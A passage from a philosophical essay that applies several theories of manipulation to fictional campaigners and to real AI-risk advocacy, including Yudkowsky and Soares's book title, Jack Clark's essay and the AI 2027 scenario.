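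This criticism concerns Noggle's 2020 article. His book and Cohen's appeared within months of each other, and their dispute has continued. In *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for the September 2026 issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics, with comments by four other authors planned for March 2027. Cohen's examples make it doubtful that all manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, but they cast little doubt on the judgement that Eva manipulates people when her pressure works that way.

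### Influence chosen without care for reasons

Klenk gives up the search for something that manipulators do to their victims' minds. He thinks that what unites them is something they fail to care about. On his account, a persuader M aims to manipulate a person S if and only if:

- (a) M aims, by means of some method m, to get S to do, think or feel b, and
- (b) M disregards whether m reveals to S whatever reasons there may be for S to do, think or feel b.

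Condition (a) is true of anyone who tries to influence people, including Ana and every teacher. Condition (b) is therefore the main test of whether someone is being manipulative. Klenk explains that the manipulator would have chosen the same method "even if it did not reveal your reasons". He adds that the manipulator need not be conscious of this.

Condition (b) concerns whether M cares about revealing reasons to S, which is different from caring whether S has them. Klenk mentions parents who know that a child has excellent reasons to do something, but who use whatever method gets the child to do it. They care about the child's reasons but not about revealing them, so on his account they manipulate, though he suspects that this is often permissible with young children. This is a problem for the sincerity defence, because an advocate who believes in the danger believes that people have reasons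 to act, but her belief doesn't show that she cares whether they see those reasons.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk says that a method reveals a reason if it makes someone more likely to act, think or feel as her reasons support *because* she recognises those reasons. It isn't enough that she happens to do the right thing, or does it for the wrong reason. Klenk holds that pictures, insinuations and displays of emotion can meet this standard as well as arguments, since people often recognise reasons through their feelings. The photograph of a diseased lung revealed a reason to the smoker in this way. An argument can also fail the standard, since even a flawless proof reveals no reasons to someone who can't read the notation.

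The account resembles Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, whereas a liar keeps track of it in order to hide it. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, says that manipulative influence is more like bullshit than lying, because the manipulator lacks a certain kind of care and need not wish anybody ill. Dunstan wanted to add bullshit to the trickery account as an extra case, but Klenk thinks a similar indifference is the essence of manipulation. This indifference is to reasons as well as truth, so the account can also cover photographs, music and sulks, which don't assert anything.

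Klenk uses "careless" in a technical sense. He calls Iago utterly negligent, even though Iago plans every detail of Othello's ruin, because Iago cares about Othello's reasons only as a way of getting him to act.

Klenk offers three kinds of counterexample to the trickery account. The first is pressure. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat what he has made. He isn't trying to give her a faulty belief, desire or emotion. If he means it, she is probably wise to eat, so the case is also a problem for the Mistake Account. The second is what Klenk calls "hijacking", in which the manipulator exploits faculties that are working properly. A politician who cares nothing for the environment learns that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins. The third is paternalism, as when the manager of a school cafeteria puts the healthy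 food where the pupils will take more of it. He wants them to eat well and isn't trying to cause any mistake.

Some of these examples are stronger than others. Philosophers disagree about whether arrangements like the cafeteria manager's are manipulative. A trickery theorist can also say that the politician's voters have a false belief about her motives. Klenk replies that this objection relies on a rule that persuaders should be honest about their intentions, and that rules about how persuaders should behave are enough by themselves to explain every case. Mark's threat is the most convincing of the three examples and the closest to what Eva does.

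### Dan's messages and Ana's images

On some evenings, the photograph of a crying child wins Dan's message tests, though it contains no information about AI. He uses it even though it doesn't show people any reasons they have, so he meets both of Klenk's conditions.

On other evenings the fair summary of the research gets more signatures than the photograph. Klenk would still call Dan's use of it manipulative, because Dan would have switched to the photograph for two more signatures. In this he is like the politician with good arguments about the environment. Klenk doesn't have to say that Dan manipulated a woman who read the summary, understood it and signed for the reasons it gave, since he treats what makes an action manipulative and what it is to be manipulated as separate questions. She has no reason to regret signing, but she might think less of Dan, as a patient might of a doctor who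 prescribed the right medicine but would have prescribed anything that paid him a commission.

Ana is harder to judge. She would drop her frightening description if she learned it was inaccurate, but on Klenk's account it also matters whether she would drop an accurate one that moved people without showing them why they should be moved.

Suppose a colleague talks to the people who signed after Ana's speech. They might say they had never understood what losing control of AI would mean for people like them, and now see why it matters. In that case the description revealed their reasons. Or they might say they felt sick and signed so they could go outside, and be unable to explain what the petition was for. If Ana would cut or rewrite the description on hearing this, even though she would lose signatures, she isn't careless. Keeping it and adding ten minutes of explanation would also show some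 care, provided she wanted people to follow the explanation. But if she wouldn't care why people signed as long as they did, she fails the test.

Ana could fail this test even if tonight's audience understood everything, because it concerns what she *would* do with an audience that didn't. Two advocates could therefore give the same speech to the same people with the same effect, and only one of them would be a manipulator. A trickery account also allows this, but the difference would then be in what the speakers believe rather than in what they would do in a situation neither has faced.

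Klenk's second formulation, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, causes some confusion. It consists of two conditionals. One says that the persuader would have chosen a different method if hers had not revealed reasons, and the other says that the method she chooses would reveal reasons. His definition says that a manipulator violates one conditional *or* the other, while his later discussion speaks of violating one *and* the other. The difference matters, as four cases show if we suppose that Ana is right about the danger:

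| Speaker | Would switch if the method revealed no reasons | Method reveals reasons | Violating either is enough | Only violating both is enough | Conditions (a) and (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | not manipulative | not manipulative | not manipulative |
| Finn | yes | no | manipulative | not manipulative | not manipulative |
| Dan with the fair summary | no | yes | manipulative | not manipulative | manipulative |
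| Dan with the crying child | no | no | manipulative | manipulative | manipulative |

If violating either conditional is enough for manipulation, Finn counts as a manipulator because his argument contains an error, even though he cares a good deal about giving people reasons. If manipulation requires violating both, Dan does not count as a manipulator whenever the most effective message happens to be a good one. Conditions (a) and (b) are the better version because they best fit the idea of carelessness.

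Klenk's conditions need an amendment to deal with Eva, however. A threat reveals a reason to comply, namely that refusing will have unpleasant consequences. Eva cares whether her listeners grasp this, because if they didn't, she would have to try something else. Taken literally, condition (b) then seems to clear her. Klenk plainly wants to count pressure as manipulation, so he should count only reasons that exist independently of the threat. With that change, Eva's warning about the neighbours is manipulative, since she doesn't care whether it shows anyone a reason to worry about AI. Her question about the children might not be. She may ask it to remind people who else is at risk, and she may be willing to drop it if it only makes them uncomfortable.

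### Recklessness about the means

Marcia Baron reached a similar position in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that persuaders manipulate if they set out to change what someone does and are reckless about the means they use, even if they don't intend to lead anyone astray. They need not be aware that they have this combination of aim and attitude.

Dan is reckless in Baron's sense as well as careless in Klenk's. The two views may differ over Eva. She might honestly believe that shame helps people see their reasons, and care very much that it does. If so, she isn't careless in Klenk's sense. But if she has seen shame make people freeze, agree to anything and avoid her afterwards, and she carries on without finding out whether it has helped anyone see their reasons, she is reckless in Baron's.

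Finn's case depends on what counts as his means of persuasion. He would stop using his graph if he learned that it showed nothing, so he isn't careless about revealing reasons. But an argument is a means of persuasion, and he used his on frightened strangers without checking it. Reckless people usually have some idea of the risk they are taking, and Finn had none. He would be a better example of recklessness if he had suspected the graph was flawed and shown it anyway.

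In her earlier work, Baron also treated keeping quiet as a possible fault. In 2003 she described manipulativeness as a vice of excess, in which a person tries too hard, or in the wrong ways, to influence others. The opposite vice is holding back when one should speak, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. Someone who believed that AI might kill everyone but never mentioned it for fear of seeming pushy would have that vice.

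### Advocates who care about effect and reasons

Nearly every campaigner cares whether her message works. If that were enough to make her careless, anyone who rewrote a speech to make it more effective would be manipulative on Klenk's account.

Choosing a message because it works usually isn't enough to make it manipulative. Suppose Ana has written five descriptions of the danger, all of which she thinks are accurate and help people understand it, and she uses the one that brings in the most signatures. She would have rejected any description that didn't reveal reasons, so she doesn't meet condition (b). She also doesn't have to care about everything her listeners want in order to avoid manipulating them. Klenk gives the example of a marketer whose poster sets out the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer isn't manipulating passers-by just because he takes no interest in their lives.

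Trade-offs are harder to judge. Suppose one speech helps 80 of 100 listeners see their reasons and brings in 30 signatures, while another helps 60 and brings in 50. An advocate who chooses the second gives up some understanding for more signatures, but she hasn't disregarded understanding. If she would also accept a speech that helped only 5 people, it is hard to say she still cares whether they understand. Klenk treats manipulation as all-or-nothing, but caring comes in degrees, and he doesn't say how much is required. His 2022 chapter describes the manipulator as someone who *ultimately* chooses a method because it works and not because it reveals reasons. On a strict reading of "ultimately", that description fits many decent campaigners, who explain things clearly because they want to stop a disaster.

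The account also seems to cover a lot of trivial influence. Cohen argues against bypass accounts by pointing out that people smile at a clerk to get better service and nobody calls that manipulation. The example is equally a problem for Klenk, since few people who smile at a clerk care whether the smile reveals the clerk's reasons for being helpful. Ana may serve biscuits at her meetings and choose a warm room. If each of these counts as a separate method, the account implies that she manipulates her audience regardless of what she says.

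Another of Cohen's examples, aimed at trickery accounts, has the same effect. Smith wakes up in a bad mood. When a stranger asks him whether the street leads to the market, he knows the answer but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Cohen thinks that Smith has lied to the stranger but hasn't manipulated him, since Smith has no interest in working on the man's mind and only wants him to go away. Klenk's conditions appear to make Smith a manipulator, because he wants the stranger to believe something and move on, and doesn't care about the stranger's reasons.

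Klenk's reply to such examples is that manipulation is morally neutral in itself, and wrong only where the situation calls for persuasion. Lovers and parents of small children often manipulate innocently, and he could say the same of Ana's biscuits. But critics who call AI advocates manipulative mean it as an accusation, and Klenk's definition alone doesn't support one. They would also have to show that the occasion called for persuasion. A public meeting about a petition plausibly does, at least when the speakers are explaining why people should sign. Klenk's account is therefore more useful for judging Dan's messages than Ana's biscuits.

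### Knowing what one would have done

Noggle preferred the persuader's own standard partly because people can tell when they violate their own standards. Klenk's account lacks this advantage. Ana may sincerely say that she would cut a frightening passage if it taught people nothing, and be wrong about herself. She has never had to make that choice, and her hopes for the petition would influence it. The thought that makes her careless may also be unconscious, so she might not find it even if she looked.

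Klenk thinks his account may make manipulation *easier* to detect, because investigators could build causal models of how a persuader's choice of method depends on whether the method reveals reasons. This is more promising for an organisation than for a single speaker. Dan tests his messages, so he has a record of what he tried and kept. If he also asked people what they had understood, but always kept the message that brought in the most signatures regardless of their answers, the record would show that their understanding didn't affect his choice. A campaign that had several times dropped a successful advertisement because viewers couldn't say what it was about would have good evidence that it wasn't manipulative.

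An advocate without such a record can still test herself. Before the next meeting, Ana could commit to cutting any passage if fewer than half the people who sign after hearing it can explain why they signed, and she could ask a colleague to hold her to it. She would learn more from this than from introspection, and if a passage failed the test, she would find out whether she was willing to cut it.

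## Emotional advocacy by AI risk campaigners, judged case by case

Ana is fictional, so we can stipulate what she believes. With real campaigners, a critic can't be certain and has to work from what they have said and published. The critic also has to decide which account of manipulation to apply, and the accounts often conflict. Shlomo Cohen and Anne Barnhill have each proposed a way to judge cases without first settling which account is right.

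### Judging without an agreed definition

Cohen doesn't think manipulation can be defined. In his 2025 book, he treats it as a cluster concept with ten criteria, none of which is necessary: the kind of intention the influencer has, the intensity of that intention, getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, lack of transparency, the effect on the target, acting for the influencer's own sake, making the target a pawn in a larger plan, and a setting in which people expect little influence. The more of these criteria an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen sees no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence.

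Ana's low sound meets many of these criteria. Her ordinary speech meets fewer, because she is open about her purpose and people at a campaign meeting expect persuasion. Her sincerity bears on only some of the ten criteria, mainly the kind of intention she has and how transparent she is. On Cohen's view, sincere belief can make an advocate less manipulative but can't clear her by itself. The sincerity defence works only if manipulation has a necessary condition that sincere advocates don't meet, and a cluster concept has no necessary conditions.

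Cohen doesn't weight the items on his list, however, so two people can agree on every item and still disagree about how manipulative a speech is overall. He also thinks people recognise manipulation by a kind of perception, and a listener who shares Ana's fear may well perceive her speech differently from one who doesn't. Even if her speech is highly manipulative, that doesn't imply she deserves much blame, since Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

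Barnhill's proposal appears in a 2022 volume that Klenk co-edited. One of her examples is an advertisement that Donald Trump's political team ran during the 2018 congressional elections. It combined pictures of a caravan of Central American migrants with video of Luis Bracamontes, a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. If its makers thought fear of Latino immigrants was appropriate, they were not manipulating viewers on Noggle's account, which gives the same verdict on the sincere racist. Some viewers, though, may see the advertisement as a perfect example of manipulation.

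Barnhill advises philosophers to identify the feature that provoked the complaint and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem, rather than spend their time deciding who is right about the word "manipulation". In this case, one Latino immigrant's crimes give viewers almost no evidence about a group of other Latino immigrants. That objection holds on any account of manipulation, whatever the makers believed.

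She doubts that philosophers will ever agree on an account of manipulation, or that people who complain of it usually have a precise one in mind. She also worries that a tidy definition would end scrutiny of some harmful influence merely because someone had mislabelled it. The sincerity defence can have this effect, because advocates who prove that they aren't manipulating anyone may still be frightening people with something irrelevant.

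People can also do harm by using the word "manipulation" too readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Skwire's complaint that two economists suspected manipulation because consumers made choices the economists considered irrational. Someone who thinks AI is harmless may similarly assume that worried people have been manipulated, because he sees no other reason for them to worry.

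Critics of AI advocacy make at least three complaints: that an advocate is insincere, that she is wrong, and that her method is bad. Her sincerity is a defense against only the first complaint.

### The certainty in a book title

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Samuel (2025), in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, reports that they mean it very literally. Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5 per cent, and Soares told her "above 95 percent". Soares even objected to the word "risk", saying that people in a car heading for a cliff shout at the driver to stop rather than discuss "gravity risk".

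The title overstates Soares's view by less than five percentage points and Yudkowsky's by half a point, far less than Ben exaggerated. An advocate who rounds 99.5 per cent up to certainty meets the tests for simplifying rather than exaggerating, because she would happily give the exact figure and it would change nobody's plans.

The title also says only that everyone dies *if* somebody builds superintelligent AI, and it is unclear whether the two percentages are conditional as well. Suppose Soares means that AI will kill everyone with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Since this can happen only if somebody builds it, the probability of death given that somebody does must be at least as high, and the title fairly reports his view. But suppose he means 95 per cent given that somebody builds it, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody will. The chance that everyone dies is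 then 57 per cent, and a reader who took the title as an unconditional prediction would be much less hopeful than Soares.

The book's title also omits a condition, which is a bigger gap than the one over percentages. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to systems built with anything like present methods and present understanding. Samuel reports that Yudkowsky still thinks it possible in principle to align a superintelligence with human values, and wants one eventually so that humanity can settle elsewhere before the sun dies. So he doesn't believe the title if it is read literally. The book supplies the missing condition, but people who only see a poster won't know about it. If Yudkowsky and Soares want those people to believe the unlimited version, they are trying to induce a belief that is faulty by their own standard. It seems more likely that they couldn't fit the condition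 on the cover and thought it made no difference to what people should do now.

Samuel objects to how their case affects a reader, and doesn't accuse them of insincerity. She is trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to compare rival arguments, but this time she felt as if she were looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, and never as both at once. She concluded that these were two worldviews, each with assumptions, evidence and values so tightly connected that a reader may miss a faulty part and find the whole more plausible than it is.

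On a bypass account that counts making deliberation worse, this could be a serious charge. But Samuel says the same of the rival story, in which AI is a normal technology that society will adapt to, so the fault isn't peculiar to frightening books. She was also able to describe the problem and start taking both stories apart, which suggests that neither had disabled her judgement. And she found many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling". (The headline's claim that the authors are "not making an argument" is therefore a larger overstatement than most of what she criticises in them.)

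The image of the cliff is easier to criticize. People in a car can see a cliff ahead, but Soares's opponents dispute that the AI industry is heading for one, so the comparison shows them how sure he is without giving them a reason to agree. He isn't tricking anyone, because he believes in the cliff, and a listener can easily reply that she doesn't see it. A critic who follows Barnhill's advice would say that Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain than the evidence allows, which is a complaint about error that he can make without mentioning manipulation.

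### Speaking as if the danger were obvious

Soares has also advised other advocates on how to talk about the danger. He argues that listeners are very good at picking up social cues, so if a speaker acts as though it is shameful to think that AI will kill everyone, people will tend to treat her as though it is. They are more likely to take the threat seriously if she treats it as serious and presents her concern as "obvious and sensible".

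This can sound like a recommendation to trick people, since a confident manner isn't evidence about AI. The main objection from others who worry about AI was milder. One replied that it is usually a mistake to act as if a belief were obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. This criticizes Soares's method without questioning whether he believes what he says.

Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to pretend. He was thinking of people who are confident that companies are racing recklessly towards something they don't understand, but who get lost in arguing among themselves over whether the chance of disaster is 25 or 90 per cent. When an official asks them how bad things are, they sound unsure about everything, even the recklessness. Another researcher, who disagrees with Soares on many subjects, endorsed the advice and pointed out that it also suits weaker positions. Someone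 who thinks only that the threat is real and deserves more attention can say so without embarrassment.

Soares's own test is whether a speaker has plainly said what she thinks the main issue is, rather than tried to cause as much concern as she can. In one of his examples of failure, a speaker fears superintelligence but talks about terrorists making biological weapons because that is easier to accept. Another thinks the danger is substantial but says it would be worth attention *even if* the chance were very small. Both sincerely want action on AI, but neither gives the audience her real reason. His advice therefore comes close to requiring that speakers also be sincere in how they argue for that action.

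However, advice about acting "as if" something were obvious will reach two kinds of speaker. One finds the danger obvious and has been hiding that behind nervous qualifications. When she drops them, she stops giving a false impression of herself. The other thinks the question is close and adopts the manner because it works. She is like Ana letting her voice tremble out of habit, and on a trickery account her performance counts against her. Soares tells her not to do it, but people tend to remember advice about tone better than the conditions attached to it.

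An advocate may be sure that the present course is reckless but unsure what to do instead. If she speaks of both with the same confidence, she misrepresents her view of the remedy. One critic, who puts the risk nearer 25 per cent, said he couldn't honestly call for the whole enterprise to stop without saying what kind of stop he meant, because he thought some ways of stopping could make things much worse.

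A bypass theorist will object that tone affects people without their noticing. Soares could answer that every speaker has some tone and may as well choose a good one. People defend nudges in the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is on a subway train so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers, and he uses the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse *this* bump. Likewise, a speaker must have some tone but can avoid one that gives a false impression. A calm speaker who believes what she says does avoid this, and she could tell her listeners why she was speaking so plainly without weakening the effect.

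A speaker's confidence can also put pressure on listeners, since people dislike doubting what everyone else seems to find obvious. The sentences Soares recommends mostly avoid this because they state the speaker's own view, which leaves the listener free to disagree. Some of the sentences he rejects begin with what "we can all agree" on.

### Appropriate fear and fear-mongering

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He recalls seeing shapes in his dark bedroom as a child and being relieved, when he turned on the light, to find a pile of clothes on a chair. He writes that humanity is now in the child's position, except that when the light goes on it sees real creatures, which are today's powerful and unpredictable AI systems. He adds that some people want to turn the light off again, and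 that some are spending a lot of money to persuade everyone that there is nothing there. Clark says he is both optimistic about the technology and deeply afraid of it.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that a California law the company had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

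This charge is about motive. Sacks claimed to know what the appeal was for, but he didn't examine the image of the dark bedroom or argue that the fear was excessive.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a similar charge but attributes the opposite purpose to the industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, he argues that AI executives talk about extinction to draw attention away from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and so escape regulation. He compares them with the tobacco companies, which protected themselves by asking for more research. As evidence, he says that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 but didn't observe it, and that European politicians took up the language of extinction while negotiating the AI Act, which the companies had reason to dislike. He also says that Musk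 had once promoted an imaginary transport system to derail plans for a high-speed railway.

The two theories are compatible if the companies want laws that burden their rivals and oppose laws that burden themselves. But when the same warnings are cited as proof of both a plot to bring in regulation and a plot to keep it out, the warnings alone can't be good evidence for either. The broken moratorium is somewhat better evidence, at least against the executives who signed, though someone can sincerely want everyone to stop and be unwilling to stop alone. Kayser-Bril himself thinks the executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than secretly agreed on it, and people can notice that a story works and still believe it.

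On Noggle's account, motive matters only as evidence of belief. Clark calls the fear appropriate in his title, which is almost exactly the second premise of the sincerity defence. Unless he is lying, that is enough to clear him of manipulation. Amodei's answer is some further evidence of good faith, because a law that applies to Anthropic and exempts start-ups would be a poor way to crush them. It isn't conclusive, since a large company can often bear the cost of a rule more easily than a company just above the law's threshold.

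Other accounts give motive more weight. Some philosophers think manipulators hide their intentions. On that view, Clark could be sincere about the danger and still manipulate people if his real purpose in frightening them was commercial. Gorin also allows for this. In Barnhill's summary of his view, some manipulators believe that what they want people to do is supported by reasons, but they aren't motivated by those reasons and would push for it anyway. To support this charge, Sacks would have to show that Anthropic would ask for the same laws even if its leaders thought AI was safe. The best evidence would be cases where its warnings conflicted with its interests.

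The imagery deserves more criticism than Sacks gave it. A creature in a child's bedroom is a monster that wants to hurt the child, so readers may fear malice when they should fear systems that nobody can reliably predict. Clark chose the word "creature" deliberately, to oppose the view that AI systems are simple machines, so he may think it moves readers closer to the truth. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) would probably disagree. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that most described AI in speculative and human-like terms. They also complain of "rhetorical escalation" in phrases such as "going rogue" and "gaining the upper hand".

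They allege error and bad method, and their criticism applies to Clark only indirectly. Their search ended in September 2024 and left out blogs, books and essays, where they acknowledge that much of this debate takes place. They also list the investor Marc Andreessen among the influential people who help spread alarmist claims, although he is one of the best-known critics of such claims.

Clark's remark about money suggests that a paid campaign has lulled the people who are calm, and Sacks's reply suggests that one has alarmed the people who are frightened. Some of the money no doubt exists on both sides, but neither remark helps a reader work out how frightened she should be.

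### A scenario with a year in its name

*AI 2027*, which a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025, tells a story about the near future almost month by month. An American company automates its own research, its systems soon exceed human abilities, and the government has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues, and the AI eventually kills most people with biological weapons and hunts down survivors with drones. In the other, development slows down and people stay in control of AI.

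*AI 2027* was meant to predict accurately, its authors said, not to recommend anything. They wrote each period by asking what would follow from the one before, without aiming for a particular ending. They then added a second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They admitted that nobody could really predict such events, but thought the attempt was useful in the way that military war games are.

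They also explained in a note that their median estimates for the arrival of such AI were somewhat later than in the story, and that 2027 was closer to their *mode*, the single most likely year. Suppose someone gives a 5 per cent chance to 2026, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028, 12 per cent to 2029, and spreads the other 48 per cent thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that it will happen after 2027. If she puts 2027 in a title, many readers will think she expects it to happen then.

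Readers who take the 2027 in the title as a prediction will believe something the authors consider mistaken. But the authors disclosed the difference, whereas Ben conceals his real estimate. Far more people see a title than read a note, so a strict trickery theorist would ask whether the authors were content to let the misunderstanding spread. One way to find out would be to ask ordinary readers when the authors expected the events to happen. If most answered 2027, the authors could no longer treat the note as a sufficient correction.

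The two endings also raise Noggle's question about whose attitudes count in a group. Kokotajlo has put the chance of a disastrous outcome at about 70 per cent, and his co-author Scott Alexander has put it a good deal lower, so the bleaker ending can't match what both think most likely. Publishing two endings seems a reasonable answer, because it shows readers that the authors consider both possible. It probably also made the project less frightening, which is some evidence that they cared about more than its effect on readers.

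Gary Marcus, among others, objected that a vivid narrative of this kind was closer to fiction than to science. Each step added to a long story makes the whole less probable, even as the detail makes it easier to believe. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before, the whole has a probability of about 35 per cent. The authors can reply that they never claimed every detail would come true, and that a different sequence could lead to the same end. But a reader who has followed one sequence step by step may find it hard to keep the others in mind.

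Bareis and colleagues quote the philosopher Alfred Nordmann on a related habit in speculative ethics, the "radical foreshortening of the conditional". A writer supposes that something might be possible, then a few pages later discusses its consequences as if it were on the way. *AI 2027* is open to this criticism because it is written as a story, and a story has to be told as though it happened. Its supplementary forecasts set out the assumptions and estimates, which can correct this impression for anyone who reads them.

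Some people think the authors are too dramatic, but one sympathetic reader complained that, in interviews and discussions, they used phrases as mild as "taking over" for a story in which nearly everybody dies. If they chose softer words to avoid sounding strange, they were giving listeners a milder impression than their own story supports.

The table gives a verdict on each case, as far as public evidence allows one:

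| Case | Trickery, by the persuader's standard | Bypass | Pressure | Carelessness | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's title | not manipulative, unless they want people to miss the condition | not manipulative, if readers can still weigh the rival view | not manipulative | probably not, since a book of arguments follows | bad method (Samuel) |
| Soares's advice | manipulative only for speakers who feign confidence | doubtful, because tone works largely unnoticed | slight, if doubters feel foolish | depends on the speaker who follows it | bad method |
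| Clark's essay | not manipulative, if he believes it | manipulative on some versions, if he hides his purpose | slight | unclear | insincerity (Sacks) |
| *AI 2027* | not manipulative, though the year may mislead | doubtful, if vividness makes it seem more probable | not manipulative | probably not, given the forecasts and second ending | error and bad method (Marcus) |

Few of these entries depend on whether the advocate believes AI is dangerous, and more depend on a missing condition, a tone, a purpose or a date.

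### Manipulation in an emergency

An advocate who fails some of these tests may also reply that, if AI might kill everyone, a little exaggeration is justified to prevent it. She may add that refusing to exaggerate would be self-indulgent because it would put her own moral purity ahead of other people's survival.

In making this argument, she abandons the sincerity defence. She admits that she manipulates people and claims only that she is right to. She could still offer both defences as alternatives, as a lawyer argues that his client wasn't there and that, if he was, he acted in self-defence. But it is hard to use both in public, because once she has said that the stakes would justify misleading people, they have less reason to believe that she isn't misleading them.

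The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Marcia Baron a view under which the argument could succeed. Manipulation is presumptively wrong, but the presumption can fail in two ways. In some settings, such as a play that stirs the audience's emotions or a feint in football, manipulation isn't wrong at all. In others it is wrong *pro tanto*, so a weightier reason can excuse it, such as the lack of any less wrongful way to prevent a great harm. Manipulation at a meeting with a petition falls under the second case, so the advocate needs such an excuse.

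Irving seems to have that excuse when he plays on Tonya's guilt to find the bomb she has hidden. He knows there is a bomb, he is talking to the person who planted it, and what she tells him will save the city. The AI advocate's excuse is weaker on each point. Informed people dispute the danger, her listeners didn't cause it, and one more signature will almost certainly make no difference. Irving has also tried giving reasons and failed, while many advocates haven't tried for long. If an honest talk would work nearly as well, even Irving's excuse wouldn't justify a dishonest one.

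She might reply that if exaggerating lowers the chance of extinction by only one in a million, it saves 8,000 of the eight billion people alive on average, which surely outweighs misleading a few audiences. But enormous stakes magnify the bad effects of exaggerating as well as the good, so they don't show which are larger. If a discovered exaggeration discredits the cause and *raises* the chance of extinction by one in a million, it causes 8,000 deaths on average. The experiments on fear appeals also offer little support for her argument, since depicting more fear seems to add hardly anything to a message's effect.

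The advocate's opponents can use the argument too. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure diseases might think that every year of delay costs millions of lives. By the same reasoning, he would be justified in misleading the public about how safe AI is. If both sides accept the argument, the public can't trust either of them about AI's safety.

Cohen (2025) is more permissive than Baron. In *On Manipulation in Politics*, he holds that some political manipulation isn't bad or wrong at all, including some that mobilises people or overcomes the lack of motivation that keeps them from taking in political information. This could excuse an advocate who uses a startling poster to fill a hall and then gives an honest talk. It is less clear that it could excuse Ben, whose exaggeration replaces the information.

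### Rights against being misled

On Sophie Gibert's Reductive View, published in 2023, manipulation is wrong only when, and only because, it infringes some other right the person has against interference. She therefore rejects the idea that manipulation needs an excuse just for being manipulation. In her abstract, published on Soziopolis, she adds that these rights are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

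Her main evidence is cases where people make others reason worse without seeming to wrong them. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, to goad him into taking foolish shots. A lawyer picks an expert witness partly because he is a charming family man. A negotiator gets a hostage-taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity, and nobody thinks she owes him an apology.

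In an unpublished reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) isn't persuaded. Parmer argues that police also lock up hostage-takers without apologising, yet locking people up is still wrong by default. The hostage-taker can't complain, because of what he has done. Parmer adds that many people do have doubts about the tactics of lawyers and negotiators, and that where such tactics are acceptable, competitive conventions that serve some common good may explain why.

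Both sides of this dispute count against the argument from stakes. People who come to hear about AI haven't taken hostages or agreed to be outwitted in a game, so if manipulation is wrong by default, they have done nothing to lose their protection from it. If Gibert is right, they may have a more specific complaint. In one of her examples, Molly wants to date Tom, who isn't tall. She truthfully tells him that their friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert suggests that this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Ben's audience would have the same right, and he infringes it more plainly than Molly does. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights and seems to produce this one when she needs it, but we don't need such a theory to see that Ben's listeners have been wronged.

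Gibert's view is favorable to Ana, because it is hard to think of a right that she infringes by honestly frightening adults who have come to hear about a danger and can leave whenever they like.

An emergency can justify infringing a right. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin, but he should pay for the broken window afterwards. To make similar amends, Ben would have to tell his audience that he never thought catastrophe was certain. An advocate who plans to exaggerate usually counts on never having to admit it, which suggests she knows her audience would react badly.

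### What exaggeration costs other advocates

Much of the harm would fall on people who never exaggerated. Critics already call the warnings a hoax or a marketing strategy, and each exposed exaggeration gives them another example. Someone who has learned what Ben really thinks will be slower to believe Ana, even though she has told the truth throughout.

The damage matters more because advocates would need the public's support for a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to all efforts to build superintelligence. The halt would have to last until researchers learned how to control superintelligence, which Yudkowsky thinks is a very long way off, and voters would have to keep supporting it while companies told them what they were missing. An advocate who expects catastrophe within weeks could reason that the damage matters less, since a man who shouts that a building is about to collapse,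 when he thinks it merely might, can clear it before anyone asks how sure he was.

Noggle observes that manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. If people accept a costly policy because someone misled them about the odds, it is doubtful that they have really consented to it. They may also withdraw their support when they find out. An advocate who won that support by claiming that catastrophe was certain would have to keep claiming so every year that none occurred, while one who had put the chance at 10 per cent could keep giving the same estimate.
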